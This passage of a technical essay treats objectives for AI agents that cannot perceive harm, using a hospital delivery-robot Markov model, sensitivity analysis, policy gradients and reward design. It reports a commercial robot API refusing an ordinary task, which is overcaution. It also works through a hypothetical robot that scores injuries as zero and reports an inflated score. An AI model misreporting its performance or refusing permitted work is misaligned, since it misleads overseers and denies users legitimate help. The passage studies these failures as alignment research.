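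Zhu, Zhao and colleagues took a simpler approach in a recent study of robot arms controlled by foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind systems such as GPT and Claude. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, present a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, along with a safety layer that reviews the model's decisions before the robot acts. They give each run one of three labels. If $h=1$ means that the run met the criterion for harm and $g=1$ that it met the criterion for success, the label is

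$$y=\begin{cases}\text{harm}, & h=1,\\ \text{safe success}, & h=0,\ g=1,\\ \text{safe incomplete}, & h=0,\ g=0.\end{cases}$$

A run that fits both harm and another class is labeled harm. In one run, GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, brought a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it directly over a power strip, so the run counts as harm. Without a precedence rule, the run would fall into two classes and the labels would not form a partition.

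The same behaviour can receive different labels in different tasks. A robot told to put a phone into a bowl of water achieves a safe success if it refuses in time. A robot told to move a cleaver into a basket when a person's hand lies on the direct path is safe but incomplete if it stops without finishing, because it could have gone round the hand. An engineer could not assign these labels from the arm's movements alone, since they depend on what the user had reason to want.

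Human reviewers decide every label. In simulation, a program checks for events such as a held object touching a person or a device entering a liquid. Zhu and colleagues treat its output only as a reference because they could not list every possible hazard in advance.

They also count potential harm as harm, meaning a situation likely to cause damage if nobody intervenes. A path that crosses a protected object counts, even if nothing spills. They argue that judging how close each run came to real damage would be subjective and make the labels inconsistent. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it puts very different events in the same class, such as an arm about to hit a person and an arm that strikes the tabletop. A hospital could use the harm rate to compare robots, but would have to divide the class before it could tell how bad an average harmful run is.

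### The standard gamble

After listing the states, the observer must assign each one a utility. The usual method, the standard gamble, rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of some utility function. The zero and unit of this function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the hospital can assign 0 to a minute of waiting and 1 to a minute of delivering.

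To find the utility $u_H$ of a minute in which someone is hurt, an analyst asks the head of nursing to choose between a certain minute of waiting and a gamble. The gamble gives a minute of delivering with probability $p$ and a minute with someone hurt with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is close enough to 1, she takes the gamble. If it is low, she prefers to wait. At the value where she has no preference, the expected utilities are equal:

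$$0=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\,u_H,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u_H=-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If she is indifferent at a risk of 1 in 101, then $p=100/101$ and $u_H=-100$.

This works in theory, but the answer is very sensitive to the stated probability. Indifference at 99 percent gives −99, and indifference at 99.9 percent gives −999, so a difference of less than one percentage point changes the result tenfold. People are bad at judging such extreme probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists errors about very high and very low probabilities among the well-documented ways in which human choices depart from expected utility.

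An intermediate outcome makes the questions easier. Suppose the analyst first asks about a minute in which the robot blocks a corridor. The head of nursing is indifferent between waiting for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of delivering and a 20 percent chance of blocking, so the formula gives blocking a utility of −4. The analyst then offers her a choice between a certain minute of blocking and a gamble between waiting and someone being hurt. If she is indifferent when the risk of injury is 4 percent, the utility of an injured minute is again −100. If she is indifferent at 2 percent, it is −200, and the two methods give different answers. The size of the difference shows how far the hospital can trust its number.

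### Learning the numbers from comparisons

Many people would find it easier to compare a robot's records from two months than to bet on injuries. An analyst can recover the weights from such comparisons, a procedure called metric elicitation.

Suppose design A spends 1,000 more minutes a month delivering than design B, but people also spend ten more minutes hurt. A waits less to make up the difference. If an injured minute is $k$ times as bad as a delivering minute is good, A is better when $1{,}000>10k$, that is, when $k$ is below 100. Picking B therefore implies that the observer's $k$ is above 100. The next question can raise A's advantage to 10,000 minutes, which tests whether $k$ is above 1,000. If the analyst initially knows only that $k$ is between 1 and 10,000, and each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, five consistent answers narrow the range until its top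 is about a third higher than its bottom.

Real answers are not perfectly consistent, and one early mistake sends this search to the wrong part of the range. Analysts therefore usually ask more questions and fit a model that allows for errors. In the most common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a constant $\beta$. For two options,

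$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U_A-U_B)}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the observer chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the observer comes to pick the better option almost every time. With $\beta=0.01$, an observer picks the better option 73 percent of the time when it is better by 100 units and 99 percent of the time when it is better by 500. The analyst looks for the weight $k$ that makes the observer's actual answers most probable.

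The model treats mistakes as random noise, but many are systematic. If the wording of the question makes injuries sound remote, every answer shifts in the same direction, and asking more questions doesn't help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without assumptions about how people go wrong, choices alone cannot even rule out that a person is systematically picking what they like least. A practical remedy for a hospital is to ask for reasons as well, and to check the fitted weight against a few standard gambles.

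### Per minute or per injury?

The time-averaged objective applies a penalty for every minute that someone is hurt. A hospital might find it more natural to apply one penalty per injury. If people recover with probability 0.1 in each minute, an injury lasts ten minutes on average, so −1,000 per injury gives the same time-averaged score as −100 per minute.

Penalizing each minute of injury and penalizing each injury once give different results when the design changes how long an injury lasts. Suppose the hospital posts staff along the route, so help arrives sooner and the average injury lasts five minutes instead of ten. Penalizing each minute halves the total penalty per injury, which is right if the hospital is worried about pain and delay. If the damage is done on impact, as with a broken hip, the penalty should stay at −1,000 per injury. Baldassarre and colleagues draw a related distinction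 between a utility function, which usually assigns value to a single state, and a reward function, which can assign value to transitions between states.

The model has to represent death as an event rather than a permanent state. If "someone has died" is a state the model can never leave, any design with even a tiny risk of death will eventually enter it and spend 100 percent of its long-run time there. A reckless robot and a very careful one then receive the same score. Applying a penalty once for each death and letting the model continue avoids this.

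Adding up minutes also assumes that each minute counts the same, whatever came before it. A hospital may not mind sixty separate one-minute waits but object strongly to a single hour-long wait, because the ward runs out of linen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of rewards that depend only on the present state. The modeller can often fix it by adding a state such as "ward out of linen". The partition then grows because of what the observer values, not because of the dynamics.

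### Can deliveries make up for an injury?

At a utility of −1,000 per injury, about 17 hours of delivering instead of waiting offsets one injury to a visitor. Many people would refuse to sign a policy with that trade-off. They might prefer to give safety absolute priority, comparing designs by harm first and considering deliveries only when two designs are equally safe. Baldassarre and colleagues offer robot designers both a strict priority and a trade-off. In their "hard hierarchy", a robot must fully satisfy a desire such as not hurting people before a mission such as cleaning the house can influence what it does. Their softer alternative combines all the desires in one utility function.

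The best argument for a priority rule is that it does not depend on a number nobody can measure well. If the right figure for an injured minute is −1,000 and the hospital wrote −100, a trade-off will accept too many injuries, but the priority rule is unaffected. It also lets the hospital assure visitors, in terms they can understand, that it will not choose a riskier robot because it is faster.

But under a strict priority for safety, deliveries count only when two designs carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens with real designs. The safest delivery robot is one that stays parked, so the priority would favour it. Zhu and colleagues found behaviour close to this in the Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots. It caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but achieved safe success in only 28 percent of them. In one task, it would not put a plate on a placemat after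 the user had mentioned a peanut allergy. A parked hospital robot might still cause harm, because patients can suffer when their medicines arrive late, so a hospital that adopts a strict priority has to say which harms the priority covers.

Zhu and colleagues' results also show how this choice can decide which of two models is preferred. Without the safety layer, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each completed 276 simulated runs. Astra had 218 safe successes and 31 harmful runs, while Gemini had 207 and 25. An absolute priority on avoiding harm favors Gemini, which had six fewer harmful runs. A trade-off favors Astra if a harmful run is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a success is good, and Gemini if it is worse than that. But another set of runs could reverse a difference of six in 276, and an absolute priority would base the decision on that difference however many more tasks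 the other model completed.

In these experiments, the safety layer reduced harmful runs and increased safe successes for both models. Each model therefore improved under any weighting that penalizes harm and rewards success, which made the dispute over their relative weights unnecessary. A designer should look for changes like this before arguing about the weights.

Many organisations settle on a limit, which is a compromise between the two rules. The hospital might allow at most one injured minute in 100,000 and pick the design that makes the most deliveries within that limit. The limit still implies a trade-off between injuries and deliveries. Tightening it a little would prevent some injuries and reduce deliveries, and the hospital accepts that rate of exchange by leaving the limit where it is. A limit is easier to explain to the public and to audit, but a numerical trade-off is more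 useful to a designer, who can use it to tell whether a small change in the robot's behaviour is an improvement.

### Whose numbers?

So far the head of nursing has answered for everyone the robot affects. She uses the robot, but a visitor shares its corridor without benefiting from it, and the hospital's owners pay for it and face the lawsuits. STPA lets any stakeholder add a loss to the list, which ensures that an injury to the visitor's ankle is included, but agreeing on how to weight the losses is harder.

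Averaging people's answers is not well defined, because the result depends on who happened to be asked. Suppose each of five nurses gives an injured minute −30 and one visitor gives it −1,000. The average is about −190, but with five visitors and one nurse it would be about −840. A more serious problem is that everyone's answer uses the value of a delivering minute as its unit, and that minute is worth a good deal to a nurse and almost nothing to a visitor. The visitor's −1,000 may therefore reflect indifference to linen more than fear of injury.

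The people asked may also misjudge the outcome. Those who have never lived with a disability often rate life with it lower than people who have it do, so a hospital that asks only healthy staff will learn how they imagine living with an injury.

One defensible arrangement is to have each group decide a different question. Patients and visitors, or people acting for them, set the limit on harm, because they bear the risk without having chosen the robot. Nurses decide what a delivery is worth. The owners choose among designs that respect the limit, and pay for the sensors or slower speeds it requires. Some conflicts will remain, since patients also want their medicines on time, but the people who gain from a faster robot won't decide alone how much risk others should bear.

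### Do single numbers misdescribe what people value?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to describing values by preferences and preferences by numbers. A utility function assumes that a person can rank any two outcomes, but some values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A nurse asked to weigh a patient's dignity against a punctual delivery may have no fixed trade-off to report, and will make one up because the analyst asked. On this view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a number represents the resulting preference without the reasons for it.

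One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed to. For a delivery robot, that might mean asking what makes a good hospital porter. People know that a good porter doesn't run in the corridors and gives way to patients on crutches, without having to calculate how many deliveries would justify an injured ankle.

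Much of this criticism is right, but it applies less to a delivery robot's score than to a plan for aligning a general assistant with everything a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for learning a reward function in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. A hospital buying a robot is in roughly that position. It has to approve some speed at corners, and each speed brings some number of injuries and deliveries. The choice implies an exchange rate between the two even if nobody writes it down, and writing it down at least lets patients see it and object.

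The number also need not be exact. The hospital can use a range, say −30 to −300 per injured minute, and check whether the preferred design changes within it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities given as intervals among the ways to represent incomplete preferences. If the same design is preferred throughout the range, the disagreement about values does not affect the purchase. If the preferred design changes, the stakeholders have found a disagreement they need to discuss, and the objection applies in full, because no calculation will settle it for them. The agreed standards, such as giving way to people on crutches, can still restrict the designs under consideration before anyone computes a score.

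### The hospital robot in one-minute steps

A small model of the robot is enough to put all this to work. It has three states, and each step lasts one minute.

| State | Meaning | Utility per minute |
|---|---|---|
| D | The robot is delivering | 1 |
| W | The robot is waiting | 0 |
| H | Someone is hurt | −100 |

Harm takes precedence, as in Zhu and colleagues' scheme. A minute in which someone is hurt counts as H even if the robot cannot detect the injury and is still driving.

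In 10 percent of delivering minutes the range sensor gives an ambiguous obstacle reading, which could mean a person close by or nothing of importance. The robot then goes ahead with probability $\theta$ and otherwise waits. Of the cases in which it goes ahead, 1 percent lead to an injury. The probability of moving from D to H in one minute is therefore $0.1\times\theta\times0.01=0.001\,\theta$, and the probability of moving from D to W is $0.1(1-\theta)$. A waiting robot returns to delivering with probability 0.5 per minute, and H gives way to D with probability 0.1. With rows for the present state and columns for the next, both in the order D, W, H, the full table of probabilities is

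$$P(\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}0.9+0.099\,\theta & 0.1(1-\theta) & 0.001\,\theta\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average wait lasts two minutes and the average injury lasts ten. The designer controls only $\theta$, which affects only the top row. A robot with $\theta=0$ waits at every ambiguous reading and never hurts anyone, so a designer who gave absolute priority to avoiding harm would choose it regardless of the other figures. A robot with $\theta=1$ never waits, and hurts someone about once in every 1,000 minutes of delivering.

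These probabilities are invented, and the model is greatly simplified. It assumes that nobody is hurt while the robot waits and that no second injury begins before the first has ended. State D also combines busy corridors at visiting time with empty ones at night, when an ambiguous reading is much less likely to be a person. The 1 percent is an average over those conditions. It can stay fixed while the designer varies $\theta$ if the robot keeps the same hours and routes and applies the same $\theta$ everywhere. If the designer moved the linen round to the night shift, the 1 percent would no longer hold, and the model would need separate states for day and night, both with a utility of 1.

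## How does a score the agent never sees change its design?

The designer of a hospital robot needs to know which changes would raise the hospital's score for it. Testing every plausible version for a month each would be slow, and the worse versions would hurt people, so Schoppers and Shapiro use a calculation called a sensitivity analysis. It yields the gradient of the time-averaged objective, which is the rate at which the score changes as the agent makes each transition more or less likely. The designer changes the agent in a direction that raises the score, then repeats the calculation on the new version.

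### From shares of time to a gradient

Let $P$ be the table of transition probabilities under the current control rule, $u$ the column of utilities, and $\pi$ the row of long-run shares of time spent in each state. One more step leaves those shares unchanged, so $\pi=\pi P$, and the time-averaged objective is $J=\pi u$. Changing $\theta$, any number the designer can set, changes $P$, which changes $\pi$ and therefore $J$.

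The designer could work out $\pi$ again for every candidate value, but there is a shortcut through relative values. The relative value of a state is the long-run gain or loss from starting there and not in a reference state. Each minute adds its utility, minus the average $J$ that the robot would have earned anyway, and then leads to a next state with a relative value of its own. If $g$ is the column of relative values and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones, then

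$$g=u-J\mathbf 1+Pg,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (I-P)\,g=u-J\mathbf 1.$$

Cao's *Stochastic learning and optimization* (2009) calls these values "performance potentials" and the equation by its usual name, the Poisson equation. The Poisson equation's solutions differ only by a constant added to every entry (*A Generalized Fundamental Matrix for Computing Fundamental Quantities of Markov Systems*, 2016), so the designer can set the reference state's value to zero.

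The gradient takes two more steps. Differentiating $\pi=\pi P$ gives

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\theta}(I-P)=\pi\,\frac{dP}{d\theta}.$$

Now multiply both sides on the right by $g$. On the left, $(I-P)g$ becomes $u-J\mathbf 1$. The shares of time always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the term with $J$ vanishes. That leaves $(d\pi/d\theta)\,u$, which is the change in the score, and so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\pi\,\frac{dP}{d\theta}\,g.$$

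The first factor is how often the robot is in the situation where the changed rule applies. The second is how much the change shifts the probability of each possible next state, and the third is the long-run value of each of those states. A change has little effect if the situation is rare, if the probabilities barely change, or if probability shifts only between states of similar value. When the change also alters the utilities, for example because a new motor is noisier, the formula needs an extra term, $\pi\,(du/d\theta)$.

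### Should the robot go ahead?

In the hospital model, $\theta$ is the probability that the robot goes ahead after an ambiguous obstacle reading. Start with a robot that always stops, so that $\theta=0$. It spends five sixths of its time delivering and one sixth waiting, and scores $J=0.833$. With delivering as the reference state, the relative values for D (delivering), W (waiting) and H (someone hurt) are

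$$g=(0,\;-1.67,\;-1008.3).$$

These figures are easy to check by hand. A wait lasts two minutes on average and loses 0.833 per minute, for a total loss of 1.67. An injury lasts ten minutes on average, and each minute brings −100 instead of the average 0.833. That is a loss of 100.833 per minute, or 1,008.3 in total.

Raising $\theta$ affects only the top row of $P$, whose entries change at the rates 0.099, −0.1 and 0.001. The gradient is therefore

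$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=0.833\,\bigl[\,0.1\times1.67-0.001\times1008.3\,\bigr]=0.833\,(0.167-1.008)=-0.70.$$

For each delivering minute, going ahead would gain 0.167 in utility from less waiting and lose 1.008 from injuries, so the robot should keep stopping. The robot has never hurt anyone, so its log contains no injured minutes. The calculation still includes the injuries that going ahead would cause, because the designer put their probability and utility into the model.

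With only three states, the designer can also solve for every value of $\theta$ at once. In the long run, the robot spends $0.2(1-\theta)$ minutes waiting and $0.01\,\theta$ minutes with someone hurt for each minute delivering, so

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1-\theta}{1.2-0.19\,\theta}.$$

This falls steadily from 0.833 at $\theta=0$ to 0 at $\theta=1$, so no intermediate setting does better than always stopping.

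If an injured minute has utility $-c$ instead of −100, the numerator becomes $1-0.01\,c\,\theta$. The score then falls as $\theta$ rises if $c$ is above about 15.8, and rises if $c$ is below it. A nurse who values an injured minute at −30 and a visitor who values it at −1,000 should therefore both want this robot to stop.

### What the robot would compute for itself

Suppose the robot computes its own score. It has no percept for injury, so it might take a minute with a hurt visitor in front of it for an ordinary wait, worth 0. Its score would then be

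$$\frac{1}{1.2-0.19\,\theta},$$

which rises from 0.833 at $\theta=0$ to 0.99 at $\theta=1$. The robot would choose to go ahead every time and would report 0.99, while the hospital's score for the same behaviour is 0. If it drove on after the collision and counted those minutes as deliveries, it would report a perfect 1.

The robot's arithmetic is correct. With H valued at 0, the gradient formula gives +0.13 at $\theta=0$, but with the hospital's utilities it gives −0.70. Both calculations use the same transition probabilities, and the sign changes only because of the utility of H, a state the robot cannot recognise.

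The designer is in a better position to do this calculation, because incident records, trials and simulations can supply information that the robot's percepts do not. The designer can then give the robot the result as a rule to stop at ambiguous readings, which it can follow without a concept of injury and without solving equations in the corridor. Russell and Subramanian give a more general reason for designing the program: programs generate actions, and "it is over programs that designers have control".

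### Corridors and wards

The model's 1 percent risk of injury is an average over everywhere the robot goes. Suppose that going ahead at an ambiguous reading leads to an injury 0.1 percent of the time in empty corridors and 1.9 percent of the time in crowded wards, and that the robot spends half its time in each. Treating the two places as separate chains gives these scores:

| | Always stop | Always go ahead | Gradient at $\theta=0$ |
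|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 0.833 | 0.899 | +0.05 |
| Wards | 0.833 | −0.883 | −1.46 |
| Averaged chain | 0.833 | 0 | −0.70 |

The robot should go ahead in corridors. The averaged chain doesn't show this, because its gradient of −0.70 is the mean of a small gain in corridors and a large loss in wards. If the robot goes ahead in corridors and stops in wards, its overall score is 0.866.

To follow the better rule, the robot must distinguish a corridor from a ward, which it could do from its position on a map. If no percept separates the two, it has to treat them alike, and stopping is still best. A designer can therefore use the calculation to find which distinctions are worth giving the robot, even though none of them lets it sense injury.

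With the same numbers, the penalty is 1.67 for waiting and 1,008.3 for an injury. Going ahead is therefore better than waiting if the chance of injury is below 1.67 / 1,008.3, or about 0.17 percent.

This is the utility lost by waiting divided by the utility lost to an injury. The corridor figure of 0.1 percent is not far below it, so the disagreement about utilities matters again. In corridors, the best rule changes from going ahead to stopping once an injured minute is valued below about −166. The nurse, who values it at −30, should therefore want the robot to go ahead, while the visitor, who values it at −1,000, should want it to stop. Going ahead there would injure someone about once in 10,000 corridor minutes, or a week of continuous driving. A hospital that allowed only one injured minute in 100,000 would have to reject the design, even though it scores higher.

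### The design loop

Each round of improvement has the same steps:

1. Estimate $P$ for the present design and compute $\pi$, $J$ and $g$.
2. Find the derivative for each transition probability the design can affect, and multiply it by the change that is practical.
3. Change the rule or sensor behind the largest gain.
4. Estimate $P$ again and repeat.

The multiplication in step 2 matters because raw derivatives can mislead. For the robot that always goes ahead, the derivative is −990 for the probability that an injury begins, which is 0.001, and only 9.9 for the probability that it ends, which is 0.1. Yet halving the first probability or doubling the second has exactly the same effect, raising the score from 0 to 0.50, because this score penalizes each minute of injury.

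Suppose the robot now goes ahead in corridors and stops in wards. Most of the remaining possible gain is in the wards, where the robot spends a sixth of its time waiting. The designer could add a better sensor that recognises half of the ambiguous ward readings as harmless, which would cut the chance of starting to wait from 0.1 to 0.05 per minute. Or the designer could make the robot restart sooner, which would raise the chance of ending a wait from 0.5 to 0.6. The derivatives of the ward score with respect to these two chances are −1.39 and 0.28, so the predicted gains are 0.069 and 0.028. Solving the chain again gives 0.076 and 0.024, so the predictions are slightly off but their order is correct.

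| Design | Score per minute |
|---|---|
| Always goes ahead | about 0 |
| Always stops | 0.833 |
| Goes ahead in corridors, stops in wards | 0.866 |
| The same, with the better sensor in wards | 0.904 |

Over a ten-hour day, the sensor is worth about 23 extra minutes of delivering, which the hospital can compare with the sensor's price. The last row assumes the sensor never mistakes a person for something harmless. It would still be worth having if it sometimes did, as long as fewer than 0.17 percent of the readings it clears lead to an injury.

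Real models are far larger, but the calculation scales well. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) uses expected totals instead of long-run averages. In a model with 1.28 million states and 1,000 adjustable parameters, its method found the most influential parameter and its derivative in about 26 minutes. Computing all 1,000 derivatives one by one would have taken about ten hours.

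### When small steps are not enough

A gradient describes only small changes to the present design, so the loop can end at a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be better. Suppose a chime would prompt people to step aside, cutting the risk of going ahead from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, but the noise would subtract 0.01 per minute from the score. For a silent robot that always stops, adding the chime lowers the score from 0.833 to 0.823, and going ahead in silence lowers it to 0. Both derivatives are negative, so the loop ends with the silent robot that always stops, even though a robot that chimes and goes ahead scores 0.94.

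A designer who suspects that two changes belong together can test them as a pair. Cao gives an exact formula for the difference between any two designs. If primes mark the new design,

$$J'-J=\pi'\,\bigl[(P'-P)\,g+(u'-u)\bigr].$$

This formula resembles the gradient formula but uses the new shares of time instead of the old ones. When the robot switches from always stopping to always going ahead in silence, the expression in brackets is −0.842 in the delivering state. Multiplying this by the new share of time in that state, 0.990, gives −0.833, which is exactly the change in the robot's score.

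The shares in $\pi'$ are never negative, so if the agent can choose its action separately in every state, a designer can improve the bracketed expression state by state without making the whole design worse. Repeating this procedure, called policy iteration, leads to the best possible design. The procedure fails when states share a percept, because the agent has to act the same way in all of them, and an action that helps in one may do harm in another. States normally share percepts when a robot is judged by things it cannot sense.

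Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, tested how much this matters. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that acts on observations that may not reveal the state. For each randomly generated problem, they ran a gradient method from 50 random starting points. When the agent observed the full state, the runs ended with almost the same score. Under partial observation, the final scores varied substantially, and a further experiment found that problems typically had several distinct local optima. Giving the agent some memory of past observations reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. These were artificial problems in which later rewards counted for less, so the results do not show how often a hospital robot would get stuck, but they are a good reason to start the loop from several different designs.

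*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that partial observation can also make it best for an agent without memory to act at random. If a charger is in the middle of a corridor whose two ends look identical, a robot that always turns left will never reach it from one of the ends, but one that tosses a coin at each step will get there eventually. The hospital robot doesn't need to act at random at an ambiguous reading, because its score changes in only one direction as $\theta$ rises.

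### Estimated probabilities and a settled long run

Every number in the calculation depends on $P$, which somebody has to estimate. If the risk in corridors were 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, going ahead there would score 0.798 and the robot should stop. If the robot has always stopped, its log can't be used to tell which figure is right. Cao lists this among the fundamental limits of optimisation: unless we know something about how a system is built, we learn nothing about how it would perform under one rule by observing it under another.

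Sensitivity analysis can at least help engineers decide where to collect more data. Badings and colleagues describe a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain, with an unknown chance of slipping on each. Rough estimates of those chances give an expected journey of 25.5 steps, but the true figure is 21.6. The estimate is most sensitive to slipping on the fourth type, with a derivative of 23.0, compared with 16.0 for the first. But the engineers already have 60 samples from the fourth type and only 12 from the first. One more sample from the first would lower the upper bound on the expected number of steps by about 2.7, while one more from the fourth would lower it by only 0.07. By the same reasoning, the hospital's engineers would measure whichever risk is both influential and poorly known.

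The method also assumes that the shares settle to the same long-run values wherever the robot starts. This fails if the model contains two or more separate traps (states or groups of states that the robot can enter but never leave), because the shares then depend on which trap it enters. Less obviously, it can fail if people adapt. Nurses who learn that the robot always stops may begin to walk straight in front of it, and visitors who have heard a chime all week may ignore it. The transition probabilities then drift, and the best design may change within a few months. Re-estimating $P$ in each round helps if the probabilities change little within a round.

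### The same derivative in other fields

Engineers were already working on derivatives of this kind before 1997, under the name perturbation analysis. Cao dates its beginnings to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when researchers applied it mainly to queues. They would take one record of a system's operation and work out how a tiny change in a parameter would have altered it. In the hospital, a slightly larger $\theta$ would leave most of the record unchanged, but occasionally the robot would go ahead where it had waited. The old and new histories would then differ for a time before merging again. The average effect of such a jump from one state to another is the difference between their relative values, and adding up these effects gives the derivative.

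Three months after Schoppers and Shapiro's talk, Cao and Chen (1997) published *Perturbation Realization, Potentials, and Sensitivity Analysis of Markov Processes*, in which they showed that relative values make the sensitivity of long-run performance easy to calculate and can be estimated from a single record. Cao and Wan (1998), in *Algorithms for Sensitivity Analysis of Markov Systems Through Potentials and Perturbation Realization*, gave algorithms that do not need the transition table. Schoppers and Shapiro cite none of the literature on perturbation analysis, though they do cite a survey of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, and a paper on learning with hidden states. Their proposal stands out because the utilities are the user's.

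Researchers in reinforcement learning call the same derivatives policy gradients, as Cao (2005), in *A Basic Formula for Online Policy Gradient Algorithms*, points out. The closest match to the hospital's problem is an algorithm called GPOMDP, which Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, designed for agents that do not observe the full state. Let $p$ be the probability that the control rule, given the latest observation, assigned to the action the agent took. After each action, the algorithm updates a running trace $z$:

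$$z_{\text{new}}=\beta\,z_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}.$$

Here $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old choices fade. The average of reward times trace then estimates the gradient.

For the hospital robot, the trace goes up by $1/\theta$ each time it goes ahead on an ambiguous reading and down by $1/(1-\theta)$ each time it waits. If someone is hurt soon after the robot goes ahead, a reward of −100 is multiplied by a positive trace, which lowers the gradient estimate. The trace's memory has to be long enough to connect the choice with its consequences. Baxter and Bartlett show that the estimate is close to the true gradient if $1/(1-\beta)$ exceeds the time the chain takes to settle, but a longer memory also makes the estimate noisier.

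In this algorithm, the control rule receives the observations, but the reward is a function $r(X)$ of the hidden state, and the agent need not compute it. The hospital could keep its own record of injuries, match it by time to the robot's log of readings and actions, and compute the gradient afterwards. In *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001) used such gradient estimates to improve control rules step by step without knowing the underlying state.

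Learning this way on a real ward would be hard to justify, because the robot has to try going ahead to learn what happens. At $\theta=0.5$ it would injure someone about every 37 hours, and a reliable estimate would take many injuries. At $\theta=0$ it would hurt nobody, but the algorithm would learn nothing about going ahead. A simulator avoids the injuries but again relies on somebody's estimate of how often injuries happen. For a model as small as the hospital's, the exact formula is quicker anyway. Baxter and Bartlett point out that policy iteration would make this formula unnecessary if the agent observed the whole state, but that the formula may still be useful when the agent observes only part of it.

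### Tuning the agent's own reward

So far the designer has adjusted a control rule directly. Some agents have no fixed rule and instead plan ahead, choosing the actions they expect to earn the most reward. The designer can change how such an agent behaves by adjusting its reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) treats the agent's reward as a set of adjustable numbers and tunes them to raise the designer's score. That score is a long-run average over states of the environment that the agent may not fully observe.

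Sorg and colleagues argue that a limited agent can do better by the designer's standard when its reward differs from the designer's score. Their main example is a simulated bird that forages in three dead-end corridors. One worm is present at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten per step. The worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that plans six steps ahead does as well as possible with the designer's score as its reward. A bird that plans only three steps ahead often sees no reward within reach and has no reason to prefer any direction.

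The algorithm calculates how a small change in the reward would alter the plan, and how the altered plan would affect the designer's score. Birds that planned less far ahead learned rewards that compensated for their shorter planning. One version could reward the bird for visiting places it had not been to recently. The designer doesn't value these visits, but rewarding them leads the bird to look in the other corridors. Birds using this version reached the best possible score if they planned three to five steps ahead, but fell short if they planned less far. A more flexible version, with a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, eventually reached the best score at every planning depth.

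The approach also helped when the birds' model of the world was wrong. Sorg and colleagues gave some birds a model that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but these birds still reached the best score. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it, but its model assumed that it could see everything. Tuning the reward raised the designer's score at every planning depth, although only slightly for birds that did not plan at all. Among birds that kept the designer's reward, planning lowered that score.

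For the hospital robot, a tuned reward might include a penalty for proceeding when a reading in a ward is ambiguous. The planner would then stop there, even though it has no model of people getting hurt. Sorg and colleagues prove only that gradient tuning settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum, so it may miss the best reward. The algorithm also needs the designer's score at every step. That is easier to supply in their experiments, where a bird can tell when it has eaten a worm, than in the hospital, where a robot tuning its reward during its rounds would need someone to tell it, minute by minute, whether anyone was hurt.

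## Can the agent be given a measurable objective that stands in for the user's?

A robot doesn't need ongoing scores from the user if the designer builds the user's judgement into its reward beforehand. It then needs only its own sensor readings and a record of its actions. Shapiro described this approach in papers from 2002 and 2003, several years before Sorg and colleagues published their method.

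Shapiro and Schachter present the designer's task as a form of the principal-agent problem, the problem of delegating to someone whose interests differ from one's own. Employers deal with it by offering incentives, such as a commission on sales. Delegating to a machine adds a difficulty, because the user and the machine "lack a common problem frame". A hospital cannot reward its robot for avoiding people's ankles if the robot represents only distances and wheel speeds.

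### Structural and functional alignment

*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) shows how much a reward alone can change an agent's behaviour. In its experiment, a simulated car learned to drive among several hundred others on an endless three-lane freeway. A fixed program listed the car's permitted manoeuvres, and a reward function determined which of them it learned to choose. A "safe driver" lost reward for being a short time from impact with the cars ahead and behind, an "airport driver" for straying from its target speed, and a "goldfish driver", imagined as carrying a fishbowl, for every manoeuvre. The resulting cars drove very differently, and the safe driver, for example, kept the longest following distance.

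The designer's problem is to find the reward that leads the agent to act as the user would want. Let $x$ be the features on which the agent's reward depends, and $U$ the user's utility, which may depend on things the agent cannot detect. Structural alignment means that the agent can affect $U$ only through $x$. In symbols, for every control rule $f$ that the agent might follow,

$$E_f[U\mid x]=E[U\mid x].$$

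Functional alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user prefers. Once structural alignment holds, the designer can achieve it by setting the reward for each perceived situation to the user's expected utility in that situation, $R(x)=E[U\mid x]$. The average reward under any control rule then equals the user's average utility:

$$E_f[R(x)]=\sum_x P_f(x)\,E[U\mid x]=E_f[U].$$

A rule that earns the agent more reward is therefore always better for the user too.

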